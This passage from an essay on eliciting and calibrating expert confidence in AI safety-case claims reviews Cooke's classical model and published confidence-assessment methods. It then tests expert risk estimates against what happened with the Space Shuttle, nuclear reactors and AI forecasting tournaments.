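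Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the method also takes time, and that finding analysts who know enough statistics is an even greater difficulty. They point out that most of that time goes into writing clear questions, which any elicitation should do anyway. In the ice-sheet study, though, agreeing on the best set of calibration questions took longer than producing them.

Calibration questions may be worth asking even if unequal weights are not worth using. An analyst can use the questions to score the equally weighted forecast and find out whether to trust the panel as a whole. Agreement among the members of a Delphi panel, for example on 80%, does not provide this check.

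### What an argument node would need

No published AI safety case appears to have used the classical model. Barrett and colleagues chose a version of Delphi instead. The subject closest to AI safety in the Delft database is probably information security, on which 13 experts answered ten calibration questions. Equal weights gave slightly better calibration (0.80, against 0.71 for performance weights), but performance weights gave more informative results.

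The classical model is hard to apply to safety arguments, whose nodes are true-or-false claims, mainly because it was built for quantities. All 45 Delft panels gave percentiles. An analyst could either turn each claim into a quantity or score the experts' probabilities directly.

#### Turning the claim into a quantity

For the offline-within-a-day claim, the question could be how many hours will pass, in the next real emergency, between the top-level safety claim becoming false and the system going offline. Suppose expert X answers 5, 15 and 60 hours. The method spreads probability evenly within each bin, so X's probability that the developer takes no more than 24 hours is

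0.50 + 0.45 × (24 − 15)/(60 − 15) = 0.59.

Expert Y answers 2, 10 and 20 hours, which gives just over 95% confidence in the claim. The panel's confidence is 77% with equal weights, but 60% with the weights from the earlier example, where Y has little influence because Y was so badly calibrated.

This approach has two weaknesses for safety claims. First, an expert who sees a 10% chance that the company will never withdraw the system cannot give a 95th percentile unless the analyst sets a maximum, such as 30 days. Second, the three percentiles do not describe the shape of the distribution beyond the 95th, so any confidence above 95% depends partly on the margin that the analyst adds to the span. This affects the seven-part argument, because each part needed about 99.3% confidence.

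Experts could also give a 99th percentile, but testing it would take far more questions. Over 20 questions, the true value would exceed a perfectly calibrated expert's 99th percentile only 0.2 times on average.

#### Scoring probabilities in bins

Cooke and Goossens describe a version for uncertain events, in which experts assign each event to a probability bin, typically 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The analyst then checks whether the events in each bin happened about as often as the bin's probability implies, so about 90% of the time for the 90% bin. This version suits argument nodes better, but Hanea and Nane report that it has had few applications and that reliable scores require many more calibration questions.

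A rough calculation shows how many. If an expert puts n claims in a bin with probability p, and a proportion s turn out true, the equivalent test compares

2n × [s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))]

with a chi-square distribution with 1 degree of freedom. For the gap typical of laboratory experiments, 90% stated against 75% true, an analyst would need about 21 claims in the 90% bin before it counted as significant at the 5% level. Distinguishing 97% from a stated 99% would take about 150 claims in a 99% bin, and the test would still miss the error about half the time.

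Hanea and Nane recommend using the same format for calibration and target questions. They cite two studies suggesting that people who are better at giving percentiles may be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. A developer following this recommendation would not score assessors on quantities and then apply the weights to their probabilities for claims, even though scoring on quantities takes fewer questions.

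#### Calibration questions for AI assessors

Hanea and Nane rank calibration questions by how close they are to the target. The best questions ask for predictions in the same field, with answers due soon after the elicitation. Predictions in a neighbouring field are acceptable, as are past results from the same field that the experts have not seen. Past results from a neighbouring field are a last resort. For instance, when a parasite had newly appeared in one species of oyster, analysts asked about the same parasite in a different oyster and a related parasite in the same one.

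AI assessors could face similar questions. For the cyber example, they might include:

| Part of the argument | Quantity to estimate | Possible calibration questions |
|---|---|---|
| The developer detects a new attack within a day | Hours from first use to detection | Detection times in unannounced exercises held soon after the elicitation |
| The developer takes the system offline within a day | Hours from the safety claim becoming false to withdrawal | Times in surprise drills; times other firms took to withdraw faulty software |
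| The evaluation represents real use | Gap between the model's success rate in tests and in use | Held-out evaluation results, such as the share of unseen hacking tasks a model completes |

Held-out evaluation results are probably the easiest to obtain. An evaluator can run the tests, keep the results secret until the experts have answered, and produce new questions with each new model. The questions could also cover what happens when a second team repeats an evaluation with better tools, or how many hours outside testers need to get past a safeguard. Such questions require experts to judge the limits of the evidence rather than recall facts.

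Twenty results from one model are not independent tests of an expert, however. If the model is more capable than everyone expected, an expert's answers may all be too low for the same reason. The calibration score assumes independence, so it would count one mistake as 20 and could give all the weight to whoever happened to guess the model's overall ability. Questions should therefore cover several models, developers and kinds of test.

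Staff who have seen the results cannot answer the questions fairly, which may exclude some of the people who know the system best. The claims also call for different kinds of expertise, since someone who predicts hacking scores well may know little about how executives behave in a crisis. Hanea and Nane suggest considering separate panels, each with its own questions, when a study spans several disciplines. They recommend at least 15 calibration questions for up to 35 target questions. The cyber example, with one panel on the technology and another on the company, would therefore need about 30 calibration questions to assess seven components.

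## Studies of people who assess safety arguments

Few researchers have studied how well people rate the claims in a safety argument. Calibration questions could show how well an AI assessor predicts test scores or drill times, but rating claims is a different task.

A study of people who assess safety arguments can measure repeatability (whether an assessor gives the same claim the same rating twice), agreement (whether different assessors give it similar ratings), acceptance (whether assessors like the method) and accuracy (whether the claims they rate highly are true more often than the rest). Poor repeatability or agreement would suggest that a single assessor's rating is a weak guide to whether a claim is true, but only a test of accuracy could show that the ratings are informative.

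### Asking for a decision and for how sure the assessor is

In several of the studies, assessors answer two questions about each claim instead of giving a percentage. *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment* (Cyra and Górski, 2011) describes this format in detail. The assessor first decides whether the claim is acceptable, tolerable, opposable or rejectable, then rates confidence in that decision on a six-step scale from "lack of confidence" to "for sure". The confidence rating depends on how much more evidence the assessor would need to be sure of the decision, and is not the probability that the claim is true.

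If the steps are evenly spaced, the decision D is 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0, and the sureness S goes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The two ratings then convert into the three quantities used in Dempster–Shafer calculations:

belief = S × D, disbelief = S × (1 − D), uncertainty = 1 − S.

One of Cyra and Górski's examples is the claim that some medical devices comply with a European directive. If the evidence shows compliance but the devices are not yet formally certified, an assessor might choose "acceptable" with very high confidence. This gives belief of 0.8, no disbelief and uncertainty of 0.2. If the devices fail one significant requirement and the evidence is substantial but incomplete, the assessor might choose "opposable" with high confidence, which gives belief of 0.2, disbelief of 0.4 and uncertainty of 0.4.

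The scale is too coarse for long arguments. Each part of the seven-part AI example needed about 99.3% confidence, but the scale has no rating between very high confidence, which counts as 0.8, and complete certainty. If an assessor rated all seven parts "acceptable" with very high confidence, belief in the top claim would be 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, and the remaining 0.79 would be uncertainty.

It is also unclear what "tolerable" means for a claim that is either true or false. In another example, an argument lists the channels through which a health system receives information. The assessor is sure that the list covers the main channels but omits some less important ones, and so rates the claim "for sure tolerable". The formula turns that rating into belief of 2/3 and disbelief of 1/3. The 2/3 is not the assessor's probability that the list is complete, because the assessor knows that it is incomplete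 and thinks that the gap matters little.

In some methods, the question analysts have to answer is even less clear. Graydon and Holloway point out that three of the twelve techniques they reviewed require analysts to rate a piece of evidence without reference to the claim it supports. A test report might be strong evidence that a model fails a task under test conditions but weak evidence that it would fail in real use, so a single rating cannot be right for both claims.

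### An experiment on repeatability

Cyra and Górski tested their method on 31 final-year master's students in information technology, who had attended a two-hour lecture on this kind of argument. They divided the students into three groups. One judged conclusions supported by several independent arguments, another judged conclusions whose premises each covered part of the conclusion, and the third judged conclusions that needed every premise to be true.

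Each student received five short arguments. For each argument, the researchers supplied ten randomly chosen sets of ratings for the parts supporting the conclusion, and the student rated the conclusion for each set. Each student therefore gave 50 ratings, and then repeated ten of them. The researchers compared the repeated ratings with the originals, and compared the students' ratings with the results of their own formulas. The table gives the typical differences, in steps on each scale:

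| Support for the conclusion | Repeat vs original: confidence | Repeat vs original: decision | Student vs formula: confidence | Student vs formula: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent arguments | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| Premises covering separate parts | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| All premises needed | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

These are root-mean-square differences, which give extra weight to large changes. A value of 1 could mean that every rating moved by one step, or that a quarter of them moved by two steps and the rest stayed the same. Random ratings would have given values of about 2.4 steps on the confidence scale and 1.6 on the decision scale. The students were therefore much more consistent than chance, but they often changed their answers when nothing else had changed.

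A difference of one step on the confidence scale can change a decision. Nešić et al. (2021) describe many of these methods as based on treating a claim as true once the calculated belief passes a threshold set in advance. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. If an assessor calls a claim acceptable with "high" confidence, the belief is 0.6 and the claim fails. If the same assessor says "very high" the next day, the belief is 0.8 and the claim passes.

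Cyra and Górski call the differences between the students' answers and the formulas' results "accuracy", but nobody checked whether the conclusions were true. They had also adjusted the number for each step on the scales to make the formulas match these students' answers as closely as possible. Graydon and Holloway object that a method fitted and tested on the same data may work only for that data. They add that a few students judging five arguments of each type may not represent professional assessors, and that people in general might judge those arguments wrongly.

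Cyra and Górski overstate how well the formulas fit. They argue that the formulas fit as well as the data allow, because the students' ratings differed from the formulas about as much as from their own repeat ratings. But a comparison of two ratings includes the random variation in both, while a comparison with a formula includes the variation in only one. If the variation is independent each time, a formula that perfectly predicted each student's average answer would miss by about 0.73 steps on the confidence scale in the first row. The actual formula missed by 1.06. The extra error must come from faults in the formula or from differences between students. The published results do not separate the two, because they include no direct measure of agreement between students.

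The repeatability figures may also be too favourable. The researchers analysed only 24 of the 31 questionnaires. One student had cheated on the repeated questions and others had not answered everything. The researchers also removed students whose answers seemed unreasonable, such as accepting a conclusion with high confidence when its premises should have been rejected with high confidence. Removing such answers makes sense when fitting a formula, but a developer with only one or two assessors has no group to compare a strange answer with.

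The students received ratings for the premises and judged what followed, without examining any evidence for the premises themselves. The experiment therefore tests how people combine confidence figures. Even perfect repeatability would have left open the main question of where the figures for leaf claims come from.

### What safety experts thought of the methods

In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence*, Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues (2014) worked with professionals and focused on the evidence. Their method divides confidence in a piece of evidence into trustworthiness and appropriateness. Trustworthiness depends on factors such as who produced the evidence and with what tools, and appropriateness depends on whether that kind of evidence can support the claim. Assessors answer checklist questions about each on a scale from "definitely not" to "absolutely",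 and say how confident they are in each answer. Software then combines the answers.

Nair and colleagues had previously interviewed safety experts about how they assess evidence, and found that the process varied substantially between experts. Experienced experts often formed an overall opinion first and gave the factors behind it only when interviewers questioned them further. Ratings of the separate factors may therefore be partly explanations of a verdict already reached. If so, combining the ratings would only reproduce that verdict, although the result might look like an independent check.

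Nair and colleagues evaluated the method by asking safety experts to watch a presentation and a demonstration video and then fill in a questionnaire. They invited people they knew and advertised on LinkedIn. Nine people took part, all with more than two years' experience in safety assurance or related work. Six agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments. Six also agreed that it covered an adequate range of factors, and one disagreed.

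Graydon and Holloway report a larger survey from a 2015 paper on the same method. Of 21 experts, four strongly agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, nine agreed and eight were neutral. These figures measure the experts' acceptance of the method. Graydon and Holloway note that survey respondents sometimes give the answers they think the researchers want, and that the papers describe no precautions against this. The experts also had no data on how well the method worked, so their opinions may be weak evidence of its accuracy.

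An error in the 2014 report shows how little such approval can establish. In its worked example, an assessor answers four questions about the people who produced a hazard log, a record of the dangers identified in a system. The combined result assigns 9.9% to medium confidence in the log, 45.2% to high and 28.1% to very high, and leaves 16.8% unassigned. The median grade is "high", but Nair and colleagues took the median of the five percentages, including zeros for the two lowest grades. This gave 9.9%, the figure for medium, so they reported "medium" confidence.

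They then used the same 9.9%, which is "very low" on their scale, as the assessor's confidence in the assessment. But they had earlier defined that confidence as the total the assessor assigned, which is about 83%, or "very high". Someone could find this mistake by working through the example with a calculator, but probably not by watching a demonstration.

The checklist questions can also test whether evidence exists rather than what it shows. Two of them ask whether there are records of the staff attending workshops and whether there is information about their competence. Graydon and Holloway observe that two hopelessly incompetent engineers could receive top marks, because a long record of poor work would count as information about their competence.

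### Surveys that supply the numbers

Researchers at the French laboratory LAAS have developed another group of methods. *Safety arguments and confidence quantification* notes that assessments of uncertainty in an argument are often subjective, and proposes expressing them as belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments*, experts give a decision on each of the lowest-level claims and their confidence in that decision. This task is closer to the problem of leaf claims than the student experiment was. The paper calls its survey of safety experts a preliminary validation of the framework.

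*Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case* applies this approach to railways. It argues that railway standards recommend techniques for making systems safe because experts believe the techniques work. The paper sets out the reasoning behind the standards as a safety argument and uses a survey of safety experts to estimate how much confidence each part deserves.

The survey makes an existing belief explicit, which could help people find its weak points. But the experts' answers are inputs to the calculation, so they can't also be evidence that the result is right. If most railway engineers overrate a technique, the standard will recommend it, the engineers surveyed will rate it highly, and the calculated confidence will be high.

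### Converting words into numbers

Researchers have several times revised the method for converting experts' answers into numbers. *Quantifying confidence of safety cases with belief functions* improves on the elicitation method in earlier papers. *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* (Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet, 2024) improves the method further and presents an alternative that uses no numbers. One reason to avoid numbers, given in *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions*, is that they are often "a naive encoding" of experts' qualitative judgements.

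In the seven-part argument, the result depends heavily on the number the analyst assigns to the assessor's words. Suppose an assessor says "very high confidence" about every part, all seven parts must be true, and they are independent. Confidence in the whole argument is then 21% if the phrase counts as 0.8, 48% if it counts as 0.9 (the value Bloomfield and Rushby give to "confident"), and 93% if it counts as 0.99. The analyst's choice of number alone can therefore make the same assessment indicate a weak argument or a fairly strong one.

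Rating confidence in words avoids this false precision, but it can hide how small doubts accumulate. For example, a rule that gives the conclusion the lowest rating of any premise would produce "very high" whether the argument had one, seven or 100 premises rated "very high". A developer using that rule would need another way to account for the argument's length. Neither words nor numbers improve the assessor's original judgement.

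Asking assessors directly for percentages would remove the step of converting their words into numbers and make it possible to score their calibration. However, an assessor who thinks only in terms of "high" and "very high" may do the same conversion privately, where nobody could inspect it.

### What practitioners want from a method

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes that researchers knew little about what safety experts considered the benefits, challenges and best practices of safety cases. It also lists criticisms of safety cases, including that they tend towards confirmation bias and fail to capture confidence and uncertainty.

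Researchers have since interviewed practitioners about methods for assessing confidence and found a gap between the published methods and what practitioners need. The researchers recommended connecting the methods to established practice and using them to communicate with the system's stakeholders. They also called for clearer details, more accessible guidance and confirmation that the methods can be trusted.

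Some of these needs do not depend on accurate numbers. If two assessors rate the claim about taking an AI system offline within a day at 90% and 40%, the difference gives them a reason to compare what they know about the company, even if neither assessor is well calibrated. But a regulator who wants to compare the 90% with a legal threshold needs that number to be accurate.

Graydon and Holloway found that the papers on eight of the twelve techniques presented the techniques as ways to judge whether a system is safe or secure enough to deploy, which is closer to the regulator's use. But few of the papers explained precisely how that decision should depend on the result. Without such a rule, a result of 80% could mean far too little confidence, just enough or plenty, and it is hard to design an experiment to test whether the method works.

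### Comparing the ratings with the truth

Graydon and Holloway concluded in 2016 that there was "no plausible justification" for relying on any of the twelve techniques when deciding which critical systems to deploy, unless research provided strong, direct evidence that the results were trustworthy. Many of the techniques depend on experts for their inputs, but none of the papers offered substantial evidence that those inputs were good enough.

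They suggested three kinds of research. The first is to check whether similar people get similar results when they apply the same method to the same argument. Cyra and Górski did part of this by asking students to repeat their own ratings. Repeatability is necessary but not sufficient, since a method that always gave "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable but uninformative.

The second is to check whether the result stays much the same when different people write acceptable arguments for the same system. An experiment outside safety engineering suggests that it may not. Participants produced widely varying structures from the same articles when they used a notation based on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose model of argument also influenced Cyra and Górski. The notation helped participants evaluate and communicate the argument in only one of two articles. Two safety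 assessors might therefore disagree about an argument's structure before they rate any of its claims.

The third is to find out whether there are fewer accidents and incidents where assessors had more confidence. Graydon and Holloway identified no study that had done this. The expert surveys do not do it either, because they collect opinions or inputs for a calculation. On this evidence, nobody has established how often claims are true when safety assessors say they are 90% confident in them.

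Graydon and Holloway say data are lacking because accidents are rare and safety arguments are usually confidential. Even a complete record of accidents might not settle which claims were true. Suppose 100 developers each claim that their system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, and each system then faces 100 demands. Assume the true failure rate is exactly one in 10,000 where the claim is true and one in 1,000 where it is false. If 99 of the claims are true, we would expect about 1.1 systems to fail at least once. If only 95 are true, we would expect about 1.4. Chance would easily hide that difference, even though there are five times as many false claims in the second case.

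The way people use safety cases also leaves some of the most informative claims untested. When an assessor has little confidence in a claim, a careful developer changes the system or gathers more evidence, so nobody learns whether the original claim was false. The claims that remain mostly have high ratings, and researchers cannot tell from those alone whether assessors can distinguish good claims from bad ones.

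Claims lower in the argument are easier to check. A surprise drill can test whether staff follow a shutdown protocol, and a second team can repeat an evaluation to see whether it gets the same result. Researchers could record assessors' confidence in such claims before the results are known. They would still need many claims, as the rough calculation for probability bins showed. Assessors would need to rate claims that the developer later corrected as well as those in the final safety case.

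An experimenter could also plant errors. Assessors would receive either a sound safety argument or a version with a hidden flaw, without knowing which, and state their confidence in each claim. In an AI evaluation, the flaw might be that the model had seen the test questions during training. If assessors gave both versions 90%, their figure would not indicate whether that flaw was present. If they gave the flawed version much less, they could at least recognise that kind of problem. The experiment would not show whether their 90% was well calibrated, because the experimenter would have chosen how many of the arguments were flawed.

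## Estimates checked against what happened: reactors, the Space Shuttle and AI

Outside safety cases, a few sets of expert estimates can be compared with what happened. Space agencies and nuclear regulators have estimated the chances of rare disasters for decades, and some of those disasters have happened. More recently, forecasters have made predictions about AI that can now be scored.

Records of experts' risk estimates checked against what happened are scarce. Rae and Alexander cite Rowe and Wright's review of studies that compared experts' risk estimates with those of lay people. The two groups gave different answers, but none of the studies showed which group was more accurate.

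### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official accident report, compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. If management's figure were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

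The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011. Challenger and its crew were lost on the 25th flight, and Columbia and its crew in 2003. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

The loss of Challenger was enough on its own to discredit management's estimate that the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000 per flight. The 24 successful flights before it had given that estimate almost no support, because even with a risk of 1 in 100, 24 flights in a row would succeed 79% of the time. But a loss on any one flight is 1,000 times as likely if the risk is 1 in 100 as it is if the risk is 1 in 100,000.

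The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. NASA analysts later took their final risk model, which included the lessons of both accidents, and applied it to the Shuttle as it was at earlier launches. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) gives the resulting risk for the first flight as 1 in 12. According to Orr (2015), the risk had fallen to 1 in 90 by one of the last flights. collectSPACE reported slightly higher early figures from the same NASA office, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

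The accident record can't show whether 1 in 12 is closer to the truth than 1 in 100, because a single accident can reveal that an estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000 but not by a factor of eight. If the risk were a constant 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row would be only 12%, which is evidence against the higher figure. The loss on the 25th flight is slightly stronger evidence for it, so the first 25 flights together are only 1.3 times as likely at 1 in 12 as at 1 in 100. The case for 1 in 12 therefore rests on the model and on what engineers learned about the causes of the accidents.

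Benjamin and colleagues also list estimates from risk assessments that span 28 years. The last column shows how many losses each estimate would imply if it applied to all 135 flights.

| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew on a flight | Implied losses |
|---|---|---|
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982, from engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| R. K. Weatherwax, 1983, with more use of failure data | about 1 in 35 | 3.9 |
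| NASA, 1995 | 1 in 131 | 1.0 |
| NASA, 1998, unpublished | 1 in 234 | 0.6 |
| NASA, 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | 1.5 to 2.2 |

Only the first two estimates are real predictions of the whole record, since later analysts knew about Challenger and the last group knew about both accidents. Of the first two estimates, the one that made more use of past failures was much closer to what happened.

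#### Where the low figures came from

NASA's management could have estimated the risk from existing flight records. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that on a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

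Each Shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, and NASA had flown 50 of them by the time one destroyed Challenger. That is a failure rate of 1 in 50, although a single failure can't establish a rate precisely. NASA then redesigned the boosters, and none of the next 220 destroyed a Shuttle.

Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* describes an earlier study that found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40. NASA disregarded that rate and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, based on "engineering judgment". An Air Force review found no quantitative justification for the change.

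Bloomfield and Rushby cite Challenger as a case in which management relied on unjustifiably precise numbers while engineers had serious concerns that they had not put into numbers. The origin of management's number complicates this lesson, because it did not come from a faulty calculation. Jones argues that NASA had largely given up calculating such risks after the Apollo programme, and that it confused the risk it wanted with the actual risk.

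Officials also misread evidence about the rubber seals in the boosters, including the seal whose failure caused the accident. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the seals to erode at all. The erosion was a reason to doubt that NASA understood the seals, but officials had treated it as evidence that NASA did.

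Before the accidents, engineers knew that the seals could fail in the cold, which destroyed Challenger, and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, which destroyed Columbia. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed risk analysis just before Challenger's last flight would have put the risk at about a fifth of its true level, because it would have given these dangers too little weight. Assessors who write down a defeater can therefore still underestimate the risk if they underrate that defeater.

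#### The main engines

Feynman collected separate estimates for the Shuttle's three main engines. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail at 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300. Management again said 1 in 100,000, while an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Feynman based his own estimate on the engines' test record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously perhaps 16 times, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so the chance of a surprise is about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting problems engineers already knew about.

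The main engines caused neither of the two Shuttle losses. If the engines had a 1 in 300 chance of destroying the vehicle on each flight, the chance of no such loss in 135 flights would be 64%. The record therefore doesn't show whether Marshall's figure or management's is more accurate. It is some evidence against the consultant's upper figure of 2 in 100, because the chance of no such loss would then be only 7%. Even this comparison is rough, because some engine failures would have ended a mission without destroying the vehicle.

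### Nuclear reactors

In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts estimate how often an accident will severely damage the fuel in a reactor's core. They list the sequences of failures that could cause such damage, estimate the frequency of each and add the frequencies. The first full assessment, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

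Analysts have no data for many of the quantities in such an assessment, so they ask experts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did this more carefully in NUREG-1150, its assessment of five American plants, completed in 1990. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150*, the NRC adopted the procedure in response to criticism of the 1975 study and of NUREG-1150's first draft.

The NRC's staff convened seven panels of three to ten experts from industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors. Specialists in decision analysis warned the experts about overconfidence and had them practise on questions with known answers. Unlike analysts using Cooke's method, the staff did not weight the experts by their answers to these questions. The experts then had one to four months to study the issues, do calculations and break each issue into parts.

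At a final meeting, the experts explained their methods to one another but did not discuss their judgements, because the staff wanted to avoid pressure to conform. Each expert then gave probabilities in private, usually to one interviewer trained in elicitation and another who knew the subject. The staff averaged the results with equal weights, and each expert checked the written record of their own judgements.

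The NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, the third part of NUREG-1150, presents the core-damage frequencies as ranges. For each plant, the 95th percentile was 10 to 100 times the 5th. The Grand Gulf plant had one of the lowest estimates, with a median of around one per million reactor-years, but its 95th percentile was above one per 100,000. The NRC advised caution with any frequency below one per 100,000, because the analysts might have left out whole types of accident.

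Experience at these five plants can hardly test the estimates. If all five ran for 40 years, they would accumulate 200 reactor-years. If the true frequency were one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of an accident-free record would be 98%. At one per 1,000, it would still be 82%. Any such test would also be only partly a test of the panels, because the NRC took many of the most important accident frequencies from plant data.

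#### Which accidents to count

The worldwide record is long enough to test the 1975 estimate. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents by the end of 2012: Three Mile Island in the United States, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union and Fukushima in Japan. By then, reactors had operated for 15,080 reactor-years, so the observed rate was about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

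The size of the gap depends on what counts as an accident. Benjamin and colleagues treat Fukushima as one accident because a single event, the earthquake and tsunami, started it. But the prediction is a rate per reactor, and three reactor cores melted there, so it could also count as three. Including less severe core damage gives eight accidents over about the same period. The last column below assumes that the 1975 figure was right and that accidents happen independently.

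| What counts | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate events with core melting | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| Reactors with melted cores | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% |
| All core-damage accidents, on the wider count | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | about 1 in 750,000 |

The 1975 study's estimate looks much worse in the lower rows, but the assumption that accidents are independent is harder to defend there, because one tsunami disabled three reactors at once. The estimate may also cover a narrower type of accident than the wider count does. The first row is the fairest test, and there the estimate looks too low, although bad luck could explain the difference.

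Two other features of the comparison make the gap uncertain. The study analysed two American plants, while the worldwide record includes very different reactors, such as Chernobyl's. Counting only American reactors would leave one accident, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. The study also reported medians, but the expected number of accidents depends on the mean. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of high values, and the 95th percentile is 100 times the 5th, the mean is about 2.7 times the median, which could account for most of the fourfold gap.

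Benjamin and colleagues partly defend the 1975 estimate. They argue that only Fukushima came from a type of risk that the analysts had known about. Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because of inadequate control-room instruments, and Chernobyl did because operators took actions that the models of the time did not cover. Excluding those two accidents, the observed rate is about one in 15,000, close to the prediction. This suggests that the analysts were good at estimating the risks on their list. But people living near a reactor are also exposed to the risks missing from that list, so the estimate of the total risk was still too low.

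They also point out that the first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the prediction. That comparison is weaker because the period ends soon after an accident, which raises the rate.

#### Fukushima's own estimate

The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) reports that Fukushima's operator, TEPCO, had estimated that core damage would occur about once in a million reactor-years at full power. The estimate covered only failures that started inside the plant, so it left out earthquakes and tsunamis. TEPCO also analysed each reactor separately and assumed that a reactor without electricity could get it from its neighbour, but in March 2011 neighbouring reactors lost power together.

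An accident at one plant is poor evidence about estimates in general, because people examine that plant's estimate only after the accident. The worldwide record avoids this problem. If every reactor had really had a one-in-a-million chance of an accident each year, the chance of three or more separate accidents in 15,080 reactor-years would have been less than one in a million.

TEPCO's figure might still have been accurate for the accidents it covered, but it would be a mistake to read it as the chance of core damage from any cause. Readers could make the same mistake with a confidence figure for an AI safety argument that covers only the kinds of misuse the developer has tested.

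The NRC does not base its decisions on these estimates alone. A risk assessment can also reveal a weak point in a plant, even when nobody can verify its estimate of the total risk. For example, the NRC's assessments showed that a complete loss of alternating-current power was an important danger, which led to a 1988 rule requiring plants to withstand such a loss. Repairing a weak point changes the plant, which makes the original estimate even harder to check.

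### Forecasts about AI

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to score because they come true or fail within a few years. The 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were either experts on subjects such as AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, or superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores their forecasts on the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025.

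Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to the progress that actually occurred on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
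| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A well-calibrated forecaster can give a low figure on one question. But if each percentage is the chance given to at least as much progress as occurred, that forecaster's figures should be spread evenly from 0 to 100% over many questions, because some results will exceed expectations and others will disappoint. The superforecasters' four figures were all at or below 20.1%. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated group would have four figures that low about once in 600 times. The experts' highest figure was 43.5%, and under the same assumption all four would be at or below that level about once in 28 times.

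But all four questions depended on the general pace of AI progress, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. They show that the forecasters misjudged this period, but provide much less evidence about how they would do in another.

On climate technology, both groups instead expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

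The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Scoring forecasters only on AI would have favored the experts without showing whether they understood AI better or just expected faster technological progress in general.

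#### What the scores can test

The tournament scores test calibration much better than a single accident can, because they cover more outcomes. But the questions were easier in that two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did well on them, because many asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. The rules would be of little use for a new AI hazard, which has no trend to extend and for which "no change" means assuming that the hazard will not appear.

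The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether people who did well on the short-term questions held different views about catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the short-term scores don't help decide whose long-term estimates to use. Short-term skill may still matter for long-term questions, but nobody can test that yet because the answers for 2100 are unknown. Calibration questions for AI assessors could have the same limitation.

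The institute has also convened panels on biological risks from language models. A forecast in this field may estimate both when AI will reach some level of skill and how likely a deliberate epidemic will be after that. Researchers can check the first estimate by testing new models, but they would need a record of attacks to check the second.

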